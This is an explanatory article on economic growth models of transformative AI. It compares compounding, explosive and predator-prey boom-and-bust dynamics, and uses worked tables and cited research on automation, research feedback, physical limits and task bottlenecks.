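# Long-run growth models of transformative AI: compounding versus boom-and-bust dynamics

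## Output, capital and the two kinds of growth equation

Long-run growth models of transformative AI are systems of equations that describe how production, investment and wages would develop over the decades after machines become able to do most or all of the work people are now paid to do. Economists built nearly all of them by altering an older theory of growth, in which a society invests part of its output in machines and buildings that let it produce more the next year, so growth compounds. A minority of authors use equations in which a boom strengthens the forces that end it, and some of these equations come from population biology. Starting from the same technology, a compounding model can give an economy many times larger by mid-century, while a boom-and-bust model can give one that has already peaked by then.

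Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and so changes the long-run growth rate. Definitions differ slightly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask instead whether machines can substitute for workers closely enough to drive growth on their own. Their test is easier to use because economists can look for the effects of this substitution in ordinary statistics on growth and wages.

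Output is the goods and services an economy produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP). Capital is the produced goods used in further production, such as machines and buildings. For AI, *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) lists robotics, data centres and computing power. The labour share is the part of the income from output that workers receive as wages. In rich countries it has stayed at roughly two-thirds while output per person grew by about 2 percent a year. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out both regularities in 1957, and transformative AI could end them.

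### Saving, depreciation and diminishing returns

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, set out the model from which most later work descends. Its core is an equation for capital:

change in capital = investment − depreciation

dK/dt = sY − δK

K is capital and Y is output. The saving rate s is the fraction of output that people save and invest instead of consuming. The depreciation rate δ is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. (Solow wrote only the first term, because he counted output after subtracting depreciation. Later authors often write both.)

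Suppose the number of workers never changes and output equals the cube root of capital, in suitable units. The cube root gives the owners of capital a third of all income, about their historical share. People save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Capital | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Growth of capital that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% |
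| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 12 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −1% |

Eight times the capital only doubles output, because the same workers are spread over more machines, while depreciation rises eightfold. At a capital stock of 8, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. An economy that starts with 12 units shrinks towards 8, and one that starts with 1 grows towards it, without either overshooting. Mathematicians call a resting point that a system approaches without oscillating a "stable node".

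If people in this example save 30 percent instead of 20, capital settles at 14.7 and output at 2.45, 22 percent higher than before, and then growth stops again. Solow's Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), states that a country that saves more grows faster for a while and ends up richer, but that its permanent growth rate depends entirely on technological progress. In the standard account, rich countries have kept growing because new technology makes each worker more productive every year, so the supply of effective labour grows along with capital.

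Solow described an exception in 1956. If capital stays productive enough as it accumulates, and people save enough, investment exceeds depreciation at every level of capital and output per head rises without limit. He treated this as one of several possible shapes of the curve. Much of the economics of transformative AI is about whether AI would give the curve that shape.

### How easily machines replace workers

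The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In a warehouse that moves boxes with porters and robots, the elasticity is zero if every robot needs a porter to steer it, because extra robots are useless without extra porters. It is infinite if a robot can do a porter's whole job, because the firm then uses whichever is cheaper. Between these extremes, if robots become 1 percent cheaper relative to porters, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 0.5 percent more robots per porter, so its spending on robots falls relative to its wage bill. With an elasticity of 2, it uses 2 percent more, so its spending on robots rises relative to wages.

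An elasticity of one is therefore the dividing line for the labour share, and it matters just as much for growth. The next table applies the standard constant-elasticity formula to a whole economy with a fixed workforce, where workers and owners of capital each start with half of income.

| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Labour share | Output, elasticity 2 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
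| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 30 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, adding capital can at most double output, and nearly all the income goes to workers because labour is the scarce input. If the elasticity is 2, output keeps rising as capital is added, and most of the income goes to the owners of capital.

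In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one, which fits the steady growth and stable labour share of the past. Above one, capital accumulation can sustain growth without technological progress, even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the elasticity needed for this may be somewhat higher than one, depending on the model's other parameters.

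### Steady growth rates and rising ones

Perfect replacement, where machines can do everything, is the easiest case to calculate. Output is then proportional to capital, and diminishing returns to capital disappear. With the same saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation rate of 5 percent, and output equal to capital, capital grows by 15 percent a year whether the stock is 1, 8 or 8,000. Because this rate is constant, growth is exponential, and capital doubles about every five years.

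Doubling times show the gap between the forecasts more clearly than percentages do. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in about two years and eight months. After 25 years, the slower economy is about 1.6 times its original size and the faster one about 700 times.

Thirty percent is the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak keeps a rebound from a disaster from counting. Growth could meet this definition at a constant 30 percent. Other authors use the word for growth whose rate keeps rising, which is a different claim about the equation:

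exponential: dY/dt = gY

rising rate: dY/dt = gYᶜ, with c greater than 1

When c is above 1, a larger economy grows by a larger percentage. If c is 2 and output starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 2 percent a year, output first doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after just over six more. The formula reaches infinity in year 50. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and *Data-Driven Automation* uses "runaway growth" to mean the same thing, output that grows without bound in finite time.

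A growth rate can also rise forever without reaching infinity at any date. In an earlier guide for readers outside economics, also titled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) distinguish Type I growth explosions, in which the growth rate rises without limit over time, from Type II, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. They add that basic physics rules out both Type II explosions and eternal exponential growth. These curves describe growth only until land, energy or something else in limited supply becomes the constraint, and their shape does not show how long that would take.

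### Predator and prey

Up to this point extra capital has at worst been useless. It has never destroyed anything. Predator-prey equations describe two linked quantities, one of which grows by depleting the other. Alfred Lotka introduced them in 1925 and Vito Volterra studied them independently, hence the name Lotka-Volterra equations. With the letters changed, the standard form in Lemos-Silva and Torres (2023), *The Lotka-Volterra Dynamical System and its Discretization*, is:

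dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

Let x be the number of sheep in a valley and y the number of wolves. Left alone, sheep multiply at the rate a, which gives the term ax. Wolves meet sheep more often when there are more of either, so the loss of sheep depends on the product of x and y, which gives −bxy. The same meetings feed the wolves and add cxy to their growth. Wolves with nothing to eat die at the rate m, which gives −my. In economic versions, the prey might be the surplus available for investment, and the predator some activity that uses it up.

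Both populations are constant when the two terms in each equation cancel, which happens at y = a/b and x = m/c. Suppose sheep grow by 10 percent a year without wolves, unfed wolves decline by 10 percent a year, b is 0.01 and c is 0.0001. The equilibrium is then 1,000 sheep and 10 wolves, with 100 lambs born and 100 sheep eaten each year. If the sheep start breeding twice as fast, the equilibrium number of sheep stays at 1,000 and the number of wolves doubles to 20. In a strict predator-prey economy, faster growth of the prey therefore raises the equilibrium number of predators but not the number of prey.

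If the populations start away from the resting point, they cycle around it. When there are fewer than 1,000 sheep and fewer than 10 wolves, the sheep recover because there are few wolves, while the wolves decline because there are few sheep to eat. Once the flock passes 1,000, the wolves have enough food to multiply too, and both populations boom. When the wolves pass 10, they eat sheep faster than the flock can replace them, so sheep numbers fall while the wolves still find enough food to keep increasing. Once the flock drops below 1,000, the wolves begin to starve, and both populations decline until fewer than 10 wolves remain and the sheep can recover. Lemos-Silva and Torres set out the general result that every path starting with some of both species, away from the resting point, is a closed loop. The populations return exactly to where they began and repeat the cycle, and the starting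 point determines the size of the swings. This depends on the equations having precisely this form.

For small swings, the length of a cycle depends only on the rate a at which sheep multiply without wolves and the rate m at which wolves die off without sheep. The length is 2π/√(am). With both rates at 10 percent a year, that is 6.28/0.1, or about 63 years. If the sheep vary between roughly 900 and 1,100, the wolves vary between about 9 and 11 and peak about 16 years after the sheep.

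Larger swings take longer. *An Exact Closed-Form Solution of the Lotka-Volterra Equations* (Boulnois, 2023) derives the exact period when the two rates are equal. By its figures, a cycle in which the flock ranges from about 160 to 3,150 lasts 74 years, and one in which it ranges from about 7 to 6,900 lasts 109. Using these equations to forecast a full AI boom and bust within ten years therefore requires much faster rates, at least 63 percent a year if the two are equal, which is a demanding assumption.

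Most economists use the first kind of equation, in which output goes back into capital and compounds. Solow said in 1987 that his model had long been part of the textbooks and the profession's common knowledge. Trammell and Korinek's closing table lists twelve long-run scenarios for AI and growth, none of them cyclical. Economists also use predator-prey equations, mainly in Goodwin's growth cycle, which Ribeiro (2025), in *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System*, treats as the standard economic form of the system. *Insights from the Lotka-Volterra Model*, an essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, complains that economists have neglected such models because they prefer ones with neat algebraic solutions. That may be partly true, but it isn't evidence that the neglected models are correct.

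### Four things called collapse

People who argue about whether an AI boom will end in collapse often mean different events by "collapse", and an equation that describes one of these events may not apply to the others.

A financial crash is a steep fall in the price of assets, such as shares in AI companies or the debt that paid for their data centres. Immediately after a crash, the data centres can still do as much work as before. The equations above contain no asset prices, so they cannot forecast a crash. Solow conceded in his lecture, a few weeks after the stock market crash of October 1987, that economists had no really good theory of what assets are worth in turbulent conditions. He also argued that an economy recovering from a slump does not return to its old path, because it has accumulated a different amount of capital in the meantime.

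The capital stock falls when investment drops below depreciation. Suppose the saving rate halves to 10 percent in the first table's economy, where capital has been steady at 8. Investment is now 0.2 and depreciation is 0.4, so capital shrinks by 2.5 percent in the first year. It keeps shrinking, more and more slowly, to 2.8, where output is 29 percent lower than before. Erdil and Besiroglu value the capital stock of the United States at $70 trillion. If 5 percent of it wore out each year, Americans would have to invest $3.5 trillion a year to keep it from falling. A crash could start such a decline by frightening off investors, but serious damage would take years of low investment.

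A lasting loss of living standards means that people consume less than before for decades or generations. This can happen because capital has fallen, but it can also happen while capital and output are both rising, if the gains go to the owners of machines and wages drop. In one scenario that Trammell and Korinek review, where machines replace workers perfectly and natural resources are limited, output grows faster than before and wages tend towards zero, so the living standards of people who live on wages would collapse despite the boom in GDP.

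Economists who include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI in a growth model usually add it as a one-time event with some chance of happening each year. Trammell and Korinek describe the catastrophic case as "complete cessation of economic activity". If humans lost control, however, machines could go on producing and investing after people had lost any say in the purpose, and the change might not show up in output figures. The basic predator-prey equations cannot produce such a catastrophe. If some sheep and some wolves are alive at the start, neither number ever reaches zero, and every trough leads to a recovery, even though a real flock reduced to seven animals might die out in one bad winter.

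## The case for ever faster growth: machines that make machines and ideas

Labour is the one major input to production that people cannot increase by investing. A company with spare profits can buy another lathe or data centre, but a country that saves more does not get more adults to run them, so extra capital brings diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on the possibility that AI removes this constraint, letting companies buy more labour the way they buy machines. If AI could also do research, a richer economy could buy new technology faster too. Either change might raise growth on its own, and the two together could make it accelerate.

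### Labour that investment can build

Dividing the capital equation by K gives the growth rate of capital in any economy:

growth of capital = s(Y/K) − δ

If machines can do all the work, output is a fixed multiple of capital, Y = qK, so Y/K does not fall and the growth rate stays at

growth = sq − δ

for as long as s and q hold up. People who keep working add some output, but it becomes negligible as the machines multiply. Economists call this linear or "AK" growth, after the letters they usually give to q and K. Trammell and Korinek interpret q as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

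Replacing workers does not automatically make q large, and growth speeds up only if the machines that replace them are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu put United States capital in 2019 at $70 trillion and output at about $20 trillion, or 29 cents a year for each dollar of capital. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, a q of 0.29 gives growth of less than 1 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore estimate growth from the price of an artificial worker. Output in their model is

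Y = B × N^0.7 × K^0.3

N is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is all other capital, and B is a constant that fits the equation to the American economy of 2019. An AI system that does the work of one average worker costs c dollars. The economy grows fastest if investors put 70 cents of each dollar into artificial workers and 30 cents into other capital. The growth rate is then about

growth = 1,262 × s/c^0.7 − depreciation

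| Cost of an artificial worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth before depreciation, with 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $7.50 | 150% |
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 30% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 13% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% |

Their central estimate of c is $15,000, which gives exactly the 30 percent that they call explosive. It combines the price of AI chips in 2023 with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith's higher estimates, which are ten times as large, would put c at $150,000, where explosive growth looks unlikely. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, so a worker that costs $150,000 today would cost less than $10,000 a decade later.

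The 30 percent figure ignores depreciation, which matters a great deal for chips. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years. If a third of the artificial workers wear out each year, along with 5 percent of other capital, depreciation lowers growth by about 25 percentage points, to 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that faster depreciation requires more saving. They calculate that a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth even if depreciation were around 30 percent a year.

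The formula also assumes that artificial workers can produce a lot with very little capital. The average American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital and produced $111,000 a year. At a c of $15,000, each artificial worker in the model's fastest-growing economy has about $6,400 of other capital and produces about $32,000. This output is possible only because the equation sets the elasticity of substitution at one, which lets plentiful cheap labour replace buildings and equipment. If artificial workers needed as much capital as people now have, a dollar of investment would bring in 27 cents a year and growth would hardly change. The truth probably lies between these cases. Part of the $390,000 is housing, which software does not need. A program that keeps accounts needs little besides its chips, but one that unloads ships needs a robot and a crane. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots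 out of c, and they estimate that a state-of-the-art industrial robot costs around $100,000.

Construction also takes time. In an appendix, they let actual investment lag behind saving. An average lag of two years cuts a growth rate of 30 percent to 21 percent, and a lag of a little over three years cuts it to 18.5 percent. They consider this a minor correction, but it takes the central estimate below their own threshold. Even 18.5 percent would be faster than any large economy has grown for long. They cite China's record as about 10 percent a year sustained, with single years of about 15 percent.

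Trammell and Korinek's version depends on fewer precise numbers. They point out that full automation can arrive without machines becoming cheaper. As capital accumulates in an ordinary growing economy, wages rise, while a robot's cost in goods can stay the same. If someone can build a machine to do any job at some price, wages eventually rise enough to make these machines worth buying. Growth then speeds up even though robots are no better than before.

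Capital could still grow at the rate sq − δ if machines replaced people only in making more machines. Suppose people are still needed to produce consumer goods, and a third of the income from those goods always goes to capital. Consumption then grows a third as fast as capital, so 30 percent growth in machines gives 10 percent growth in consumption, and workers keep their share of income. This requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and people of exactly one in consumer goods. With a lower elasticity, the shortage of labour would hold consumption back however many machines there were.

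This assumes a constant q. Once labour no longer limits production, inventors have a strong incentive to make machines more productive, and if q rises, so does the growth rate. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

### Research as part of the loop

Growth theorists describe research with an equation of its own:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

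A is the level of technology, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as technology advances.

For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated this ratio at about one third for the American economy. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to improve technology by 1 percent a year, and each doubling of technology takes eight times the effort of the last. A human population cannot increase its research effort at that rate indefinitely.

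If AI does the research, however, research effort can grow with output, because companies can spend part of any extra income on more artificial researchers. Suppose a 1 percent increase in all the inputs that investment can build raises output by d percent. Better technology raises output directly, and investing the extra output in more capital raises it again, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − d) percent. Research effort rises by the same percentage, and with Bloom's estimate technology then improves by a third of that.

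| Returns to inputs that investment can build (d) | Extra output from 1% better technology | Further improvement in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (machines, with human workers) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.67 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.95 (everything except natural resources) | 20% | 6.7% |

When people still do the production, each round of improvement is half the size of the one before, and the feedback fades. When machines do nearly everything, each round is larger than the last. The dividing line is

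λ/β + d = 1

Above this threshold, growth accelerates towards infinity in finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition, as do Trammell and Korinek in different notation. Since Bloom's ratio is about 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that d only has to exceed 0.68. If d equals one, any positive return to research is enough.

This arithmetic underlies the main conclusion of Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*. Automating production is enough for a large acceleration even if nobody automates research, but automating research alone may not be. In their simplest model of automating only research, with Bloom's ratio and a growing population, technology's long-run growth rate rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, which is not explosive growth.

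### What infinite output means

Dividing the earlier equation for a rising rate, dY/dt = gYᶜ, by Y and writing e for c − 1 gives

growth rate = g₀ × Y^e

Output Y starts at 1, so g₀ is the initial growth rate. Under this equation, Y^(−e) falls by e × g₀ every year. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after 1/(e × g₀) years, when Y becomes infinite.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, with Bloom's ratio and a λ of one, give an e of about 0.24 if machines do all the work and natural resources impose no limit. The next table compares this value with an e of one, which means much stronger feedback.

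| Initial growth rate | Years to infinity, e = 0.24 | Years to infinity, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 208 | 50 |
| 10% | 42 | 10 |
| 30% | 14 | 3.3 |

Output cannot become infinite, so the equation has to stop holding before the date it gives. In the earlier example, where growth starts at 2 percent a year and e is one, output reaches 100 times its original level after 49 and a half years, six months before the equation makes it infinite. By then the growth rate is 200 percent a year, and the economy would have to double its stock of factories in about four months. Construction times would probably slow growth well before energy ran out.

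The result can still mean that growth does not tend to settle at a steady rate, and that only a new constraint would stop it from rising. Any date it predicts is unreliable, because halving e doubles the wait, and estimates of research productivity are far too inaccurate to rule out an error of that size.

### Whether research alone could be enough

Bloom's one third is an average for the whole economy, and the ratio looks much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Trammell and Korinek calculate from the same study that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving it, which gives a λ/β of about five if chip research has not benefited from progress elsewhere. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the pace of improvement in AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers.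 The software has probably improved faster, so its ratio is probably above one. If it is, software could improve at an accelerating rate even on a fixed stock of chips. Both estimates could be too high. Software researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips.

There are also reasons to expect AI researchers to be better than an equal number of human ones. As research has expanded, it has drawn in less able people, and correcting for this raises the estimated economy-wide ratio from one third to three fifths. With AI, a laboratory can instead run many copies of its best researcher. An AI system can also be made larger, while human researchers are separate brains that exchange information slowly.

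In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) treat research as a network. Progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and so does automation. Technological feedback occurs when sectors improve one another's research, and economic feedback occurs when higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns, so no single sector has to reach that threshold on its own.

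A simplified version with two sectors shows why. Suppose that artificial researchers run on chips, so their effective number is proportional to the quality of the chips multiplied by the quality of the software. AI does a fraction f of the research in each sector, and r is the sector's λ/β. If the effective number of artificial researchers rises by 1 percent, each sector's technology eventually improves by f × r percent, and those improvements raise the number again. Leaving out the economic feedback, growth is explosive if

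(f × r in chips) + (f × r in software) > 1

If chip research has an r of five, AI that does only 5 percent of it contributes 0.25. Fully automated software research then needs an r of just over 0.75, instead of the more than one it would need on its own.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, a point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Weak feedback is enough to produce a date that close. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means software efficiency has roughly doubled each year. A quantity that starts out growing this fast reaches infinity in six years with an e of only 0.24. The result depends mostly on the assumption that software research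 is completely automated, and the six years should count from whenever that happens. Davidson and colleagues find that bottleneck tasks do not overturn the result as long as automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough.

The amount of automation that doubles growth may also be close to the amount that makes it explosive. Below the threshold, feedback multiplies the long-run rate of progress by about 1/(1 − m), where m is the sum on the left of the two-sector condition. The rate doubles when m is 0.5, triples when it is 0.67, and becomes explosive when it reaches one. If AI worked only on chips, doing 10 percent of the research would roughly double the long-run rate of progress, and doing 20 percent would make it explosive. An economy also takes years to approach its new long-run rate, so growth figures might look ordinary while AI was passing the threshold. Trammell and Korinek accept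 that the theory implies very little warning in economic data. Slow growth today therefore neither refutes the theory nor supports it.

Trammell (2026) has since raised a serious objection to this whole line of argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The research equation lets a large enough R produce any rate of progress. But Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out improvements, see what happens and try again. AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million artificial researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results.

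At any moment, then, there is a maximum rate of progress that extra researchers cannot exceed, and the outcome depends on how fast better tools raise it. If the ability to divide and coordinate research improves as fast as research effort grows, the earlier conclusions still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable after research is automated, but he says hardly anyone has studied how fast the maximum rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Until someone does this on a large scale, forecasts of when an explosion would happen will depend on an unmeasured rate.

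Weaker profit incentives could also slow growth. An inventor earns money from a better process only until someone else improves on it. If automated research shortens that period, investors have less reason to fund research, and in one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partial automation of research lowers growth. The problem would be smaller for research funded by governments, or by a company with few competitors.

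Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary surge in research on this scale could bring forward the automation of production, where the feedback is stronger.

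### Data as a by-product of work

Production, as well as research, may lead to better machines. *Data-Driven Automation* models data as a by-product of production, because AI systems learn a task from records of people or machines doing it. More output generates more data, which makes machines more productive at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones.

Without new capital, this process is powerful but slow. The share of tasks left to people declines as a power of time. In the simplest case, a share of 10 percent after ten years would fall to 5 percent after twenty and 1 percent after a hundred. Capital without new data cannot produce runaway growth in this model either, because machines would have a fixed productivity at each task, and accumulating them could at best give the constant growth rate sq − δ.

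With both, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply, capital wears out quickly and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A version with only one task shows why. Saving turns output into machines, the machines produce more data, and the data raises q. Data never wears out, so q never falls, and the growth rate sq − δ keeps climbing.

"Finite time" can be very long, though. Suppose doubling the data raises the productivity of machines by only 7 percent. The growth rate of capital then rises roughly with the capital stock to the power 0.1. If capital initially grows at 10 percent a year, it takes a century to become infinite. The result also requires that each additional hour of work provide something new to learn, which seems doubtful for tasks that AI systems have already done billions of times.

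### Physical limits

The most common objection to all these models is that the Earth is finite. Nobody in this literature denies that, and the disagreement is about how much more the economy can grow before it reaches physical limits.

Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If every dollar of output continued to need as much energy and built-up land as it does now, the economy could grow by 30 percent a year for about 16 years before it used up the land, and 32 years before it used up the sunlight. Such limits would end explosive growth within a generation but would not prevent it, and the economy would by then be at least 60 times its present size.

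Scarcity of natural resources might slow growth long before any of them ran out. The share of income that goes to their owners, now below 5 percent, gives some idea of how much. If that share stays constant and technology improves at an unchanging rate, automating production raises the share of income earned by inputs that investment can build from 33 to 95 percent, and long-run growth rises from 2 percent a year to roughly 27. If AI also does the research, the condition λ/β + d > 1 still holds comfortably, since d is 0.95. With Bloom's ratio, the resource share would have to reach about a third before growth stopped accelerating.

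If natural resources are hard to replace, their share of income rises as everything else becomes plentiful, and eventually output can grow only as fast as people or machines learn to use them more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first. But they mention in a footnote that estimates of how easily other inputs can replace energy tend to be low over short periods and higher over long ones. Redesigning equipment takes time, and an economy that doubles every two or three years has little of it, so resources may limit growth earlier in a fast boom than their 5 percent share today suggests.

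Since the rise of farming, growth rates have increased about thirtyfold and run into one major new bottleneck, the limited speed at which human populations grow. Erdil and Besiroglu apply a simple statistical rule to this record and get a cruder estimate, a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold. They think the real chance is considerably lower, because labour and capital together now seem to have returns well above 0.68. But a single past case can't support much confidence in either estimate.

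Governments could also stop the process on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, where "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent. They give the example of England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. AI may be easier to control at first, because training it takes large, visible data centres, but that advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

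After weighing these and other objections, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all of the economy's tasks, and they call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They warn against just adding up the objections, because several depend on the same uncertainty about how well plentiful automated work can make up for a shortage of the work AI still cannot do.

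## The case for steady growth: the tasks that hold output back

Most economists who expect growth to compound without exploding accept that AI will keep improving quickly. But an economy needs many kinds of work, and they think the kinds that improve slowly eventually limit all the others.

### An economy made of tasks

The usual way to write this down comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which began as a working paper in 2017. In their task model, output depends on a large number of tasks, and people or machines can do each one:

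Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is one half, the equation becomes much simpler:

1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

The average speed of a journey in stages of equal length follows the same rule. A driver who covers both halves of a trip at 50 kilometres an hour averages 50. Speeding up only the first half can't raise her average above 100, even if that half takes no time at all.

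Now suppose people do all the work in an economy, spread evenly over the tasks, and machines then take over half the tasks and can do any amount of them for free. If the displaced workers stay idle, output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many workers, so output doubles again, to four times its original level. It then stops rising, because the machines already do unlimited amounts of their tasks and there are no displaced workers left to move. Further growth has to come from people getting better at the remaining tasks or from machines taking over more of them.

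Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". With an elasticity below one, every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits total output. Scarce tasks also become relatively more expensive and take up more of people's spending, while the free tasks drop out of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why health care and education keep getting more expensive. Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

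The model can also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. With σ at one half, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow by about 4 percent a year indefinitely. Capital's share of income can also stay constant, because machines do more tasks but each task they do gets cheaper. Growth accelerates only if the yearly rate of automation rises. Aghion and colleagues accepted that growth could explode if AI automated all of production and research.

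### Measuring automation, then projecting it

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines have taken over human tasks. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that have been essential to American industries for decades, then estimate how automated each one was at different dates. By these estimates, the share left to people in private business as a whole fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or about 1.7 percent a year.

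They also estimate that machines get better at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, later growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra capital and labour do not explain) would have been 87 percent lower. So most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at the tasks they already did.

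Jones and Tonetti use ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half that estimate, the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In their projections, output funds research and research speeds up automation, much as in the explosive models. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. One scenario continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

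| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require people |
| Extra output that 1% more output eventually generates | 0.95% | 2.06% |

Growth can explode only if the value in the last row is above 1 percent. The first scenario's estimate of 0.95 falls just short, so its growth rate has a ceiling, but one as high as 19 percent a year. The economy approaches that ceiling so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice. The estimate is also too close to the threshold for anybody to be sure which side the real economy is on.

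In the second scenario, growth does explode. A rough one-equation version of the model reaches infinite income 23 years after the start, while the full simulation takes about 40 years, a delay that Jones and Tonetti attribute to weak links. The simulated economy was already growing at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, so it is safer to read the simulation's "2060" as four decades after machines everywhere start improving like computers than as a calendar date.

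The numbers have changed since the March 2026 draft. In Charles Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent, while the slow scenario barely changes. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after hearing Jones speak, dates the 13 percent to 2040 and gives the newer elasticity as 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in a third people always keep 3 percent of tasks. When AI continues past patterns, all three give nearly the same path for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first version and falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the third, which is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. Nobody can therefore tell from past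 growth figures which version is right.

### How much free thinking would be worth

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same case for a wider audience. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Several of those technologies also automated parts of research. Jones thinks AI may simply be the next invention that keeps growth from slowing, although he also considers acceleration a real possibility. He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

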